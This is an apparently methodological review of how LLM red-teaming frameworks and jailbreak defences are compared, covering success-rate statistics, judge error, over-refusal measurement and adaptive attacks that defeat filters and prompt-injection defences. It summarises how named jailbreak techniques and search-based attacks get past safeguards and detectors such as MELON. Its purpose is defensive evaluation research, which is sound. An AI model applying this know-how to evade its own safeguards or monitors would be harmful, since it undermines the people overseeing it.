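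Someone should check each goal against a written policy before the test. Dropping every goal that the target answers without an attack would instead remove different goals for different targets, so their results would no longer be comparable.

### A comparison of four scanners

Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) held almost none of this equal when they compared real tools in *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*. They describe their comparison as the first hands-on one of its kind. In the second half of 2024, they ran garak, PyRIT, Giskard and Meta's CyberSecEval on four models, with about 5,000 prompts in total. Each tool used its own prompts and its own judge. The table gives the jailbreak success rates they reported.

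| Scanner | Prompts | Command R | Llama 3 8B | Mistral Small | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 73% | 39% | 59% | 55% |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 51% | 45% | 47% | 49% |
| Giskard | 90 | 57% | 10% | 18% | 8% |
| PyRIT | 310 | 8% | 7% | 30% | 9% |

Brokman and colleagues' data can't support their conclusions that garak's attacks are of the highest quality and that tools with fixed prompts attack more effectively than those in which an LLM writes the prompts, because the tools' attacks had different goals. In one garak test, the model was asked to play a character and replied in that character that it would help "with the utmost caution and safety in mind". Brokman and colleagues counted this as a successful attack that garak's judge had missed. A PyRIT attack in the same set of examples sought advice on hiding one's tracks online, and getting a model to give harmful help is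 much harder than getting it to adopt a persona.

Even taken at face value, the ranking depends on the target model. CyberSecEval ranks above garak on Llama 3 8B, and Giskard is second on Command R but last on Mistral Small and GPT-4o. Some samples are also very small. PyRIT's multi-turn attacks succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4o, but with only 20 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 66%.

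The paper's evaluation of the judges is its more useful part. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand and found that a scanner could misclassify up to 37% of attacks in a category. One Giskard rule treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, so it passed a reply in which the model offered to produce unethical content. They rate PyRIT's judge as the most reliable, but several of PyRIT's printed error figures are implausibly small, such as 0.1% for a set of 20 prompts, where a single mistake would be 5%. If these are fractions misprinted as percentages, correcting them would raise PyRIT's average error from about 8% to 12% and Giskard's from 9% to 11%, which would put Giskard ahead.

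All four tools have changed a lot since then, so the figures are of historical interest. The advice on choosing a tool remains more useful because it is based on features: a ready-made suite works well for a company with many different applications, and an adaptable tool works well for a team that tests a single product closely.

### Over-refusal when ranking defences

Testers also use frameworks to rank defences, such as two filters for a customer-service chatbot. A filter that blocks every message would reduce any framework's success rate to zero and rank first. Testers therefore also have to measure over-refusal, which is how often the defended system refuses harmless requests. Comparing two frameworks on one fixed target doesn't require this, since the target's over-refusal rate is the same for both. According to *AdversariaLLM*, neither garak nor HarmBench includes an over-refusal test,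 so testers have to add one.

The Safety Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced on 1 December in *Toward a safer future* (2026), measures both the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers. The score averages the two, with more weight on refusals. The index covers 56 models and combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of common attack techniques. The harmless requests concern the same kinds of harm as the harmful ones, so a model can't do well just by avoiding a subject.

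Averaging the two rates reduces the problem but may not remove it. Suppose the refusal rate on harmful requests gets 70% of the weight and the answer rate on harmless ones gets 30%. A system that refuses everything scores 70, while one that refuses 65% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones scores 68, even though only the second is usable. Reports should therefore give both rates beside a combined score.

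Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This is a reasonable way to measure what a determined attacker can get from each model, because someone who runs an open model can leave the classifiers out. But a company can't learn from the results which model would be safest behind its own filter.

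Tests of over-refusal also have weaknesses. XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes, no longer separates models well, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page lists it as saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's version of a newer test, *OR-Bench*, detects refusals by matching stock phrases, which can misclassify replies just as it does when used to judge attacks.

The system prompt must also be the same when testing attacks and harmless requests. A model trained to resist attacks under one system prompt may be robust but overcautious with that prompt, and less robust but less cautious with another. Testing attacks under the first prompt and harmless requests under the second would then make the defence look robust without being overcautious, even though users would not get that combination under either prompt.

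Some evidence suggests that refusal strictness accounts for much of what safety tests measure. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: refusal strictness, truthfulness and the handling of harm that depends on context. A defence tested only on harmful requests may therefore score well simply because it is strict.

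### How many attempts a comparison needs

Suppose one framework truly succeeds on 15% of attempts and another on 8%. A tester wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the test's power) and accepts a 5% risk of reporting one when there is none. For independent attempts, the number that each framework needs is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for the chosen risk and power. This gives $7.85\times(0.1275+0.0736)/0.0049$, or about 320. Software such as the Python library described in *evalci* (2026) does the calculation.

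Attempts are rarely independent, however. A framework may send ten variants of each goal, and if one variant of an easy goal succeeds, the others probably will too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction for this, the design effect:

$$\mathrm{DEFF}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts per goal and $\rho$ is the correlation between attempts at the same goal. With ten attempts per goal and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so each framework needs about 900 attempts, spread over 90 goals.

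| True success rates | Independent attempts per framework | Ten variants per goal, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 | 1,080 |
| 15% and 8% | 320 | 900 |
| 4% and 2% | 1,140 | 3,190 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,670 | 13,080 |

The last two rows are typical of hardened targets, where confirming even a twofold difference takes thousands of attempts. Judging errors increase the number needed. With the judge from the earlier hardened-target example, true rates of 4% and 2% are measured as 8.4% and 6.7%, and telling those apart takes about 3,800 independent attempts instead of 1,140.

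Adding variants can't make up for too few goals, because $g$ goals never provide more information than $g/\rho$ independent attempts, however many variants each goal has. With a correlation of $\rho = 0.2$, 50 goals are equivalent to at most 250 independent attempts, fewer than the 320 needed to tell 15% from 8%. Panfilov and colleagues used 50 goals for each pair, which is enough to show a trend across 600 pairs but not to detect a small difference between two of them.

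The correlation depends on the attack. In the invented example from the section on counting attempts, attack A has a correlation of zero because its chance of success is the same on every goal. Attack B, which works on only some goals, has a correlation of about 0.51 and, with ten attempts per goal, a design effect of 5.6. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), drawing on research on medical trials, notes that small pilot runs usually give poor estimates of the correlation, so it is safer to plan for a range of values.

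Running both frameworks on the same goals reduces the number of attempts needed, because the tester can compare them goal by goal and goals that are hard for both no longer add noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which this kind of pairing made tests several times more powerful. The figure of 900 assumes no benefit from pairing, so it is higher than necessary if the same goals are hard for both frameworks. Pairing helps little if they succeed on different goals.

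Pairing doesn't remove the need to account for clusters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined nine pairs of models ranked next to each other. The benchmark was too small to separate four of the pairs when the questions were treated as independent, and six after a correction for the questions' 14 subject categories. For one pair, the correction raised the number of questions needed from 432 to 13,621.

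For attacks that adapt to the target's replies, the tester also has to decide what counts as one attempt. Kaur argues that a hundred messages, each based on the last reply, make up a single trial. The same applies to PAIR and Crescendo. A second trial means starting again with a new random seed and no memory of the first.

Published results often don't make clear what is being counted. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced at least one response that the judge rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the number of responses rated this way. Readers can therefore calculate the rate per prompt, about 1.2%, but not the rate per response.

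### A short protocol

1. Give both frameworks the same goals, after a person has checked each one against the written policy. Send every goal without an attack as well, with as many attempts as the attacks get.

2. Set the same limit per goal on attempts and on compute or money, and use the same attacker model. Then repeat the test with each framework's default attacker.

3. Save every response and score all of them with one outside judge that neither framework used during its search. Panfilov and colleagues did this with the HarmBench classifier. Check the judge against human labels on each target.

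4. Fix all settings before the final run, and run it on held-out targets, meaning models that neither framework's developers used for tuning. Add one model that is known to be weak, because a framework that fails against it probably has a software fault. Goals can leak too, and Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data.

5. Calculate the confidence interval for the difference by drawing whole goals at random, with all their attempts, and repeating this many times. With only a handful of goals the interval will still be too narrow, so the remedy is more goals.

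6. Publish the raw logs wherever it is safe to do so, and otherwise give them to an outside reviewer. They should contain the exact input, the response, the settings and the verdict for every attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their critique because the existing logs lacked the detail they needed to recalculate the published rates.

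## Strong peaks on weak targets or steady results on hardened ones

Some frameworks have one technique that works very well, while others have several that all work fairly well. Targets also differ, with some having strong defences and others almost none. People often mix up these two differences when they argue about whether peaks or steady results matter more. For instance, they may compare one tool's best technique on an undefended model with another tool's average on a defended one.

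### Averages, peaks and coverage

Let $r_t$ be the share of goals that technique $t$ reaches on a given target, $S_t$ the set of those goals, and $w_t$ the share of the framework's attacks that use the technique. With $G$ as the full set of goals,

$$\text{average}=\sum_t w_t r_t,\qquad \text{peak}=\max_t r_t,\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_t S_t\right|}{|G|}$$

A tester can measure all three on a weak target and again on a hardened one.

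Coverage is the share of goals that at least one technique reaches, so it can't be lower than the peak. Suppose a framework has three techniques that each reach 12 of 100 goals. The average and the peak are both 12%. Coverage is also 12% if all three techniques reach the same goals, but it rises to 36% if no two techniques reach the same goal.

The average depends on the mix of techniques, which users can usually change. Adding a technique that never works lowers the average but doesn't change the peak or the coverage, except by using up attempts. Steadiness can also mislead, because a technique that almost never works is steady across targets.

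### Orq's comparison of three frameworks

Orq, a company whose platform helps customers build AI agents, compared its own framework, Evaluatorq, with Promptfoo and DeepTeam in *Three Red-Teaming Frameworks, One Judge Panel, 5,624 Attacks*. Orq tested GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Medium, each as a weak agent with a minimal system prompt, as a hardened agent, and as a plain model with no agent around it. The hardened agent differed from the weak one only in its system prompt, which told it what to refuse, kept it to its role and restricted its output format.

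GPT-5.4-mini wrote the attacks for all three frameworks. The attack goals came from five categories in a list of LLM risks by OWASP, a software security nonprofit: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, unsafe output, unauthorised actions and leaks of the system prompt. Each framework ran once with its usual range of techniques and once with its five strongest multi-turn techniques.

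A panel of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-5) judged every response by majority vote and was unanimous on 83.1% of them. On the same attacks, the frameworks' built-in judges counted between 0.86 and 2.47 times as many successes as the panel. DeepTeam ranked first by its own judge but last by the panel.

The table sets out the panel's results for the two kinds of agent. Orq gives some of the peaks only approximately.

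| | Evaluatorq | Promptfoo | DeepTeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weak agent | 47.3% | 28.7% | 22.0% |
| Peak, weak agent | about 56% | 80% | at least 45% |
| Average, hardened agent | 14.9% | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| Peak, hardened agent | about 15% | about 11% | about 15% |

The frameworks rank in the same order by average on both agents, so anyone who chose a tool by its average on the weak agent would have made the same choice on the hardened one. With only three frameworks, though, two unrelated rankings would agree one time in six.

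The highest results on the weak agent were poor predictors of results on the hardened one. Promptfoo's 80% came from a multi-turn technique called "goat", which fell to 5% on the hardened agent, where four other Promptfoo techniques did better. DeepTeam's Bad Likert Judge fell from 45% to 10%, and its Tree Jailbreaking from 29% to 3%.

On the hardened agent, Evaluatorq's average was more than three times DeepTeam's, but their best techniques did about equally well. DeepTeam's best technique was its version of Crescendo. A tester who ran only that technique would have done roughly as well as with Evaluatorq, so DeepTeam's low average comes from its other techniques.

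The second run supports the same conclusion. DeepTeam used only its five strongest multi-turn techniques, and its rate over all targets rose from 8.0% to 15.8%, while Promptfoo's fell from 16.0% to 13.9%. This put DeepTeam ahead by 1.9 points, which is too little to rule out chance. Reliably detecting a gap that small would take about 5,500 attacks per framework, and the whole benchmark has only 5,624 for all three.

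Most of DeepTeam's gain must have come from giving more attempts to the stronger techniques. Orq attributes the gain to dropping weak techniques such as Base64 encoding (7.8%) and mathematical disguises (7.7%), but those rates are close to the first run's average of 8.0%, so removing the two techniques could hardly have changed that average.

### How far Orq's conclusions hold

Hardening the system prompt narrowed the gap between Evaluatorq and DeepTeam from 25 to 10 percentage points, and Orq says that "the tool gap collapses" as a result. But the ratio between the two tools' results grew from 2.2 to 3.2. With a fixed number of attacks and the default mix, a tester would find more than three times as many flaws in the hardened agent with Evaluatorq as with DeepTeam, so the choice of tool still matters there.

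The company also reports that the choice of framework explains 17% of the variance in results, the type of target 39%, and the victim model and risk category 20% to 24% each. It got these figures by removing one factor at a time from a regression and measuring how much worse the regression fitted. The four shares add up to about 100%, so they only divide up the variation that these factors explain. If the four together explained a fifth of all variation, the framework would account for about 3.5% of the total.

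The shares also depend on which agents were compared. Including an agent with almost no defences makes the type of target look very important. Its share would have been smaller if both agents had been fairly well defended.

GPT-5 Mini had success rates of 8% to 14%, compared with 15% to 39% for the other two models. Orq warns against concluding that it is safer, because the attacker, GPT-5.4-mini, is a close relative and may avoid writing exactly the attacks that would work on it. This is plausible, but a safer model would produce the same figures. Repeating the test with an attacker from another company would help distinguish between the two explanations.

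A content filter on the attacker model blocked many of DeepTeam's attacks before they reached the target, so Orq calls DeepTeam's rates lower bounds. The rates are lower bounds only if the blocked attacks would have succeeded more often than the others, and without the filter they could have gone up or down.

The agents' tools existed only as descriptions in the system prompt, so an attack on them could at most produce text that looked like an unauthorised action. Orq also switched off Evaluatorq's ability to tailor attacks to an agent's tools, to keep the comparison even. The company has an interest in the result, but it acknowledges the possible bias, names no overall winner and has published the data.

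### Different defences, different rankings

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured 17 attacks on nine models, then repeated 16 of them against eight defences other than a system prompt, first with each defence alone and then with all eight together. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised the mild requests in this evaluation. LAA, which combines a ready-made template with a random search for an effective ending, did best without defences, reaching 100% of the goals on DeepSeek-V3 and 87% on average.

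The table shows average success rates across the models. GCG's figures cover only the five open models because it needs their weights. Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the prompt. Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta for detecting jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3, one of the judges that Wan and colleagues compared, serves here as a filter.

| Attack | No defence | Self-Reminder | Llama Guard 3 | Prompt Guard | All eight |
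|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAA | 87% | 79% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 38% | 59% | 19% |
| PAIR | 64% | 57% | 33% | 56% | 16% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 55% | 41% | 57% | 36% |
| GCG | 57% | 51% | 17% | 12% | 2% |

LAA ranked first both without defences and against Self-Reminder, but Prompt Guard blocked it completely. Chu and colleagues explain that attacks built on a fixed template produce similar prompts, which a classifier can learn to recognise. PAIR and TAP instead generate a new prompt in ordinary language for each goal, and DrAttack splits the request into harmless-looking fragments.

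Across the 16 attacks, success without defences did not predict success behind all eight: the rank correlation was about −0.06, where 0 means no relation. Orq's averages kept their order partly because each one pools many techniques, whose individual rises and falls can cancel out. Orq also hardened its agents only with a system prompt, and LAA stayed in the lead here against that kind of defence.

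These results are weaker evidence for PAIR and TAP than they appear. Plain requests, with no attack, succeeded 42% of the time on the undefended models, and many were so mild that a filter would probably let them through. Some of PAIR's 16% success rate and TAP's 19% may therefore come from requests that needed no jailbreak. Finding out how much would require the plain requests' success rate behind the same eight defences.

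Base64 encoding was steady but useless. It succeeded 16% of the time both without defences and behind Prompt Guard, far below the 42% for simply asking.

Chu and colleagues suggest that researchers give lower priority to attacks like LAA. That goes too far, because a model without a filter that blocks these attacks remains exposed to them, and an attacker might be able to adapt the template to get past the filter.

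*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* shows that the same attacks can rank in opposite orders on two filtered targets. The table gives its GPT-3.5 results for LAA, SequentialBreak and ReNeLLM. SequentialBreak hides the request in a longer template, such as a list of questions, and ReNeLLM has an LLM rewrite the request and embed it in a harmless-looking task. Each rate is the share of 100 goals that the attack reached within its attempt limit, which stayed the same in every row.

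| Defence on GPT-3.5 | LAA | SequentialBreak | ReNeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Self-Reminder | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| Two input filters | 0% | 21% | 50% |
| Two output filters | 3% | 55% | 9% |

ReNeLLM reached more than twice as many goals as SequentialBreak when the filters checked the prompt, but SequentialBreak reached six times as many as ReNeLLM when they checked the reply. The pattern was the same on Vicuna, a much weaker open model. With all four filters on GPT-3.5, SequentialBreak reached 16% of the goals and ReNeLLM reached 4%.

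LAA fell to zero, but random-search attacks can survive other defences. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) proposes one and tests it under 23 attack conditions, scoring replies for harm on a scale up to 10. The random-search attack's median score was 10 without the defence and 8 with it, while a cipher attack's fell from 9 to 2. The paper's explanation is that the search can find a new ending after small changes to the input. An overall success rate therefore depends on how many attacks of each kind the test includes.

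The effect of a system prompt also varies. It cut attack success by 68% to 79% in Orq's test, but Self-Reminder cut it by only 18% on average in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*. The difference could be because the CASCADE attacks had up to 80 attempts per goal and needed only one success, and because the targets were older chat models. Orq's agents also had a narrow role, which probably makes out-of-role requests easier to refuse. Orq's reduction of about 70% was measured on those agents and doesn't show that better system prompts help that much in general.

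### Narrow holes in strong models

A low average success rate on a hardened target can hide an attack that usually works. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models with the same goals and judge. The most robust model was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, with an average success rate of 9.1%. Half of the attacks never succeeded on it, but one called Mousetrap, which has the model decode a disguised request step by step, succeeded 82% of the time, and another succeeded 51% of the time.

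These two attacks account for about half of the average. Since coverage is at least as high as the peak, the 30 attacks together reach at least 82% of the goals. A framework with only the other 28 would average about 5%, and its users would probably conclude that the model is safe.

GPT-5.1 was vulnerable to different attacks. The average success rate against it was 29.5%, with six attacks at 0% and one, JAIL-CON-CIT, at 94%, though JAIL-CON-CIT never succeeded on GPT-OSS-120B. TAP, among the steadiest attacks in the tests by Chu and colleagues, scored 0% on GPT-5.1. The ranking of attack families also depended on the target. Attacks that refine a prompt using the target's replies beat those that try many independent variants by 71.5% to 45.0% on GPT-4, but lost to them by 26.8% to 50.9% on GPT-5.1.

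Fang and colleagues ran each attack with the settings from its original paper, so the number of attempts differed between attacks. That makes small gaps between them unreliable, but it can hardly explain a swing from 0% to 94% for a single attack run with the same settings.

These gaps also matter for Orq's most practical advice, to drop single-turn disguises such as Base64. Those disguises stayed below 13% in its benchmark, while multi-turn techniques averaged 28%. But Mousetrap and JAIL-CON-CIT are also single-turn attacks that disguise the request, though in much more elaborate ways than Base64. An average is also the wrong basis for dropping a technique. A tester should first check whether the technique reaches any goals that the others miss.

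Maple and colleagues suggest a measure of how far an attack's typical variant falls short of its best one:

$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{peak}-\text{average}}{\text{peak}}$$

By this measure, an attack with a peak of 80% and a VSM (Variant Sensitivity Measure) of 0.8 averages 16%, while one with a peak of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 averages 40%. The measure depends heavily on which variants the tester includes. Bijection learning, the made-up code from the section on counting attempts, had a VSM of 0.80 on Mistral-7B. By the paper's definition, six of its 36 variants left all 26 letters unchanged, so their encoded text was ordinary English. Those six, which included the best variant, averaged 66%, while the other 30 averaged 6%. The high VSM therefore comes mostly from mixing coded and uncoded requests.

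Coverage depends less on such choices, because adding a useless variant can't lower it. But it rises with the number of attempts, so comparing two frameworks by coverage requires giving both the same attempt limit.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, National University of Singapore, 2026) tested four frameworks, PyRIT, Promptfoo, DeepTeam and Dreadnode's agent, on 46 scenarios in ten open-source applications, including a coding assistant and a banking assistant. For each scenario, a program checked the application's logs and data to see whether the attack had broken the security policy. The frameworks succeeded in 21.0% to 25.4% of runs, and together they covered 18 of the 46 scenarios (39%).

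The two rates correspond to 29 and 35 successes in 138 runs. A gap of six successes could easily be chance, so the test doesn't distinguish the best framework from the worst. Each scenario was run three times, so 35 successes must come from at least 12 scenarios, and the other three frameworks can have added at most six scenarios to those that one of the leading tools found alone. They may still be worth running if the added scenarios include a serious flaw.

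### Which number suits which use

The case for peaks is strongest when the aim is to find flaws in one product. An attacker will use whatever works best on it, and a tester should do the same. Maple and colleagues regard this as the strongest objection to their call for reporting averages. But the peak has to come from that product or one with similar defences. Promptfoo's users could learn little about the hardened agent from an 80% peak on the bare one.

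Steady results help most when the tester can't tell in advance which technique will work. Suppose a tester can run 200 attacks against a hardened target. Framework A has ten techniques that each succeed 15% of the time. Framework B also has ten, but only one of them ever works, and it also succeeds 15% of the time.

| Plan for 200 attacks | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Framework A, any mix | 30 |
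| Framework B, spread evenly | 3 |
| Framework B, 10 trials of each technique, then the remaining 100 on whatever worked | about 14 |

On the third plan, the tester finds the working technique during the trials about 80% of the time, since $1-0.85^{10}\approx 0.80$, and otherwise spreads the other 100 attacks evenly. For a tester who runs trials first, A is only about twice as useful as B, although it is ten times as useful by the average. A is ten times as useful in practice for someone who scans dozens of applications with default settings and never adjusts the mix.

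Developers who replay saved attacks after each update need prompts that still work when the model changes. Chu and colleagues took prompts optimised on Vicuna and sent them to eight other models. LAA's prompts succeeded 63% of the time on average, while PAIR's succeeded 40% of the time, the same as plain requests. They also repeated the attacks on GPT-3.5 every two weeks over seven months in 2024. When OpenAI switched to a new version in February, every attack they tested except PAIR became less effective. PAIR stays effective when it can search again on the new model, but its saved prompts seem to lose their advantage over plain requests once the model changes.

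When testing a claim that a system is robust, coverage on a similarly hardened target matters most. Calling a system robust means claiming that none of the goals can be reached, so a single working technique refutes the claim even if the average success rate is low. A low average is therefore weak support for robustness, as the GPT-OSS-120B results show. A high peak on a weak target shows only that the software works.

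### Targets that nothing breaks

Testing frameworks only on the most hardened targets can make them impossible to rank, because they may all score zero. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, five attacks on an undefended GPT-5.4-mini achieved between 2% and 74% of 200 HarmBench goals. With the strictest combination of defences in place, none of the five achieved any, so the test no longer distinguished the strongest attack from the weakest.

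Researchers call this a floor effect. Zero successes limit how high the true rate can be (see the section on cost), but the limit is the same for every framework with the same number of attempts.

Information is lost well before success rates reach zero. Suppose framework A's odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are always three times framework B's. This is similar to the gap between Evaluatorq and DeepTeam, whose odds differed by a factor of 3.2 on the weak agent and 3.6 on the hardened one. The sample-size formula from the previous section then gives the number of independent attempts each framework needs.

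| B's success rate | A's success rate | Attempts per framework |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% | 240 |
| 40% | 66.7% | 50 |
| 10% | 25.0% | 100 |
| 1% | 2.9% | 800 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 7,900 |

Comparing frameworks takes the fewest attempts on a target that they break about half the time. Testing on very weak targets also wastes attempts, because most attacks succeed there. On GPT-3.5, all 30 attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt scored at least 50%, and several reached 100%.

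*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* found attack success rates near zero in trial runs on the most advanced models, so it compared defences mainly on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Differences between defences were measurable on these models, but the rankings may not carry over to stronger ones. The paper also mentions that providers may tighten the filters for accounts that repeatedly break the rules, in which case a long test changes the system it is testing.

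Testers can reduce the problem by adding defences to one model step by step, for example a stricter system prompt, then an input filter, then an output filter. They run every technique at each step. Some steps will fall in the range where differences are measurable. Because the model stays the same, a drop in success is due to the added defence. On GPT-3.5, for instance, the system prompt hardly affects LAA, SequentialBreak or ReNeLLM, the input filters stop LAA, and the output filters stop LAA and most ReNeLLM attacks.

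The steps should include different kinds of defence as well as stronger ones, because a newer model can be harder to break with one attack and easier with another. SequentialBreak achieved 98% of goals on GPT-4o but only 7.5% on the newer GPT-5.4-mini, while LAA rose from 9% to 74%. The two tests used different lists of goals, but that could hardly explain such large changes in opposite directions.

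Testers can grade goals in the same way. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, all four frameworks failed on 28 of the 46 scenarios, so those 28 didn't affect the ranking. On the other 18, the success rates were about 54% and 65%, compared with 21% and 25% on all 46. The 28 are still worth keeping because they show what current tools can't do, and a better framework may succeed on some of them. But a benchmark meant for ranking needs enough goals that some frameworks reach and others don't.

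## Attacks adapted to a particular defence

Prompt Guard completely blocked LAA in the tests by Chu and colleagues, but they didn't adapt LAA's template to the filter. An attacker whose messages keep getting blocked will change them, and the result doesn't show how long that would take.

*AlcaTRAz* distinguishes three attackers. The first doesn't know that a defence exists, the second knows that some defence is active but not its exact rule, and the third knows the rule and can optimise attacks against the whole defended system. The paper's experiments used fixed attacks, so they measured robustness only against the first attacker, and the paper doesn't claim robustness against the third. Tests that use a framework's stock attacks have the same limit.

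### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers first met this problem with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. The usual attack changes the pixels in many small steps, using a gradient that shows which changes make the right answer less likely. Some defences made the gradient useless, for instance by making the classifier's output jump when the pixels changed slightly. The attack then failed even though adversarial examples still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences at a leading conference relied on this effect, and presented attacks to overcome it.

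*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of developers who tested their defences with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 recent defences they examined. Many developers had reused an attack tailored to an earlier defence. Others had optimised a quantity that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so the attack could fail even if the optimisation was perfect. The attacks that broke the defences used well-known tools and were simpler than those in the original papers. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each needs tuning to its defence.

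To avoid such tuning, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a suite of four different attacks with no settings to adjust, described in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported for all but two models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses it.

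In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) measured how much a fixed suite of attacks misses. Their program combined reusable parts into a new attack for each of 24 defences. On ten of them it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, the fixed suite, and on the other 14 it did about as well or slightly better. AutoAttack was therefore nearly enough for more than half of the defences, but a tester couldn't have known which ones from its results alone.

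Language models have no equivalent of AutoAttack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that algorithms needing little compute break image defences better than any person can, but skilled people still often beat algorithms at attacking language models. Small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, so gradients are a poor guide to finding attacks on text. Developers have mostly tested LLM defences with old lists of attack prompts, or with a generic attack such as GCG run with little compute.

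### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks reached about 90% or more against ten of the 12.

| Kind of defence | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting over 95%, Prompt Sandwiching over 95%, RPO 98% |
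| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Separate filters | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Checks hidden from the attacker | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel over 80% |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker switched it to, which was about the same as without the defence.)

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the defended system, keeps the most promising ones and uses them to propose better ones. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of this loop. The gradient version changes individual tokens, the reinforcement learning version trains an attacker model on the scores, the search version uses an LLM to rewrite the best earlier attempts, and in the fourth version people write the attacks. For each defence, the researchers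 picked the attacks they expected to work best. They used gradients only against RPO, where reinforcement learning did slightly better. They also checked the successes by hand, because the attacker sometimes learned to exploit the scoring instead of breaking the defence.

The gap between static and search attacks was widest for the two prompting defences against injection. Spotlighting uses markers to show the model which text to trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent uses tools such as email and Slack, and allowed the search attack up to 800 queries per scenario. The next table gives more detail for two of the models.

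| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

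The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. A tester who relied on it would have judged all eight systems equally secure, even though search could break each of them in 47% to 81% of scenarios.

The 1% figure comes from applying Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a favourable case because the model's training had already reduced the static rate to 5%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static rate only from 30% to 28%, so even a stock attack was enough to show that it hardly helped there.

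Nasr and colleagues' conclusion that prompting defences add no robustness is a little too strong. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, a difference of about 22 scenarios in 80. That difference is too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios, but results from search attacks vary a lot between runs, and each scenario was run only once.

They also warn against using their numbers to rank the defences, because each test followed the benchmark in the defence's original paper and the attacks differed too. Even in the AgentDojo table, the Protect AI rates leave out some scenarios. PIGuard looks strongest on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence.

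The results for MELON help to separate how much an adaptive attacker gains from seeing the defended system's responses and how much from knowing the defence's design. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear again. On Llama 3.3 70B, the static attack succeeded 23% of the time. A search that used the defended system's responses, but no information about MELON, succeeded 76% of the time, and adding a full description of MELON raised this to 95%. Most of the gain came from the responses, so keeping the design secret would have helped only a little.

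*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison with seven of the same defences on a small open model. It likewise warns that a defence chosen for its results against static attacks can fail once the attacker optimises against it.

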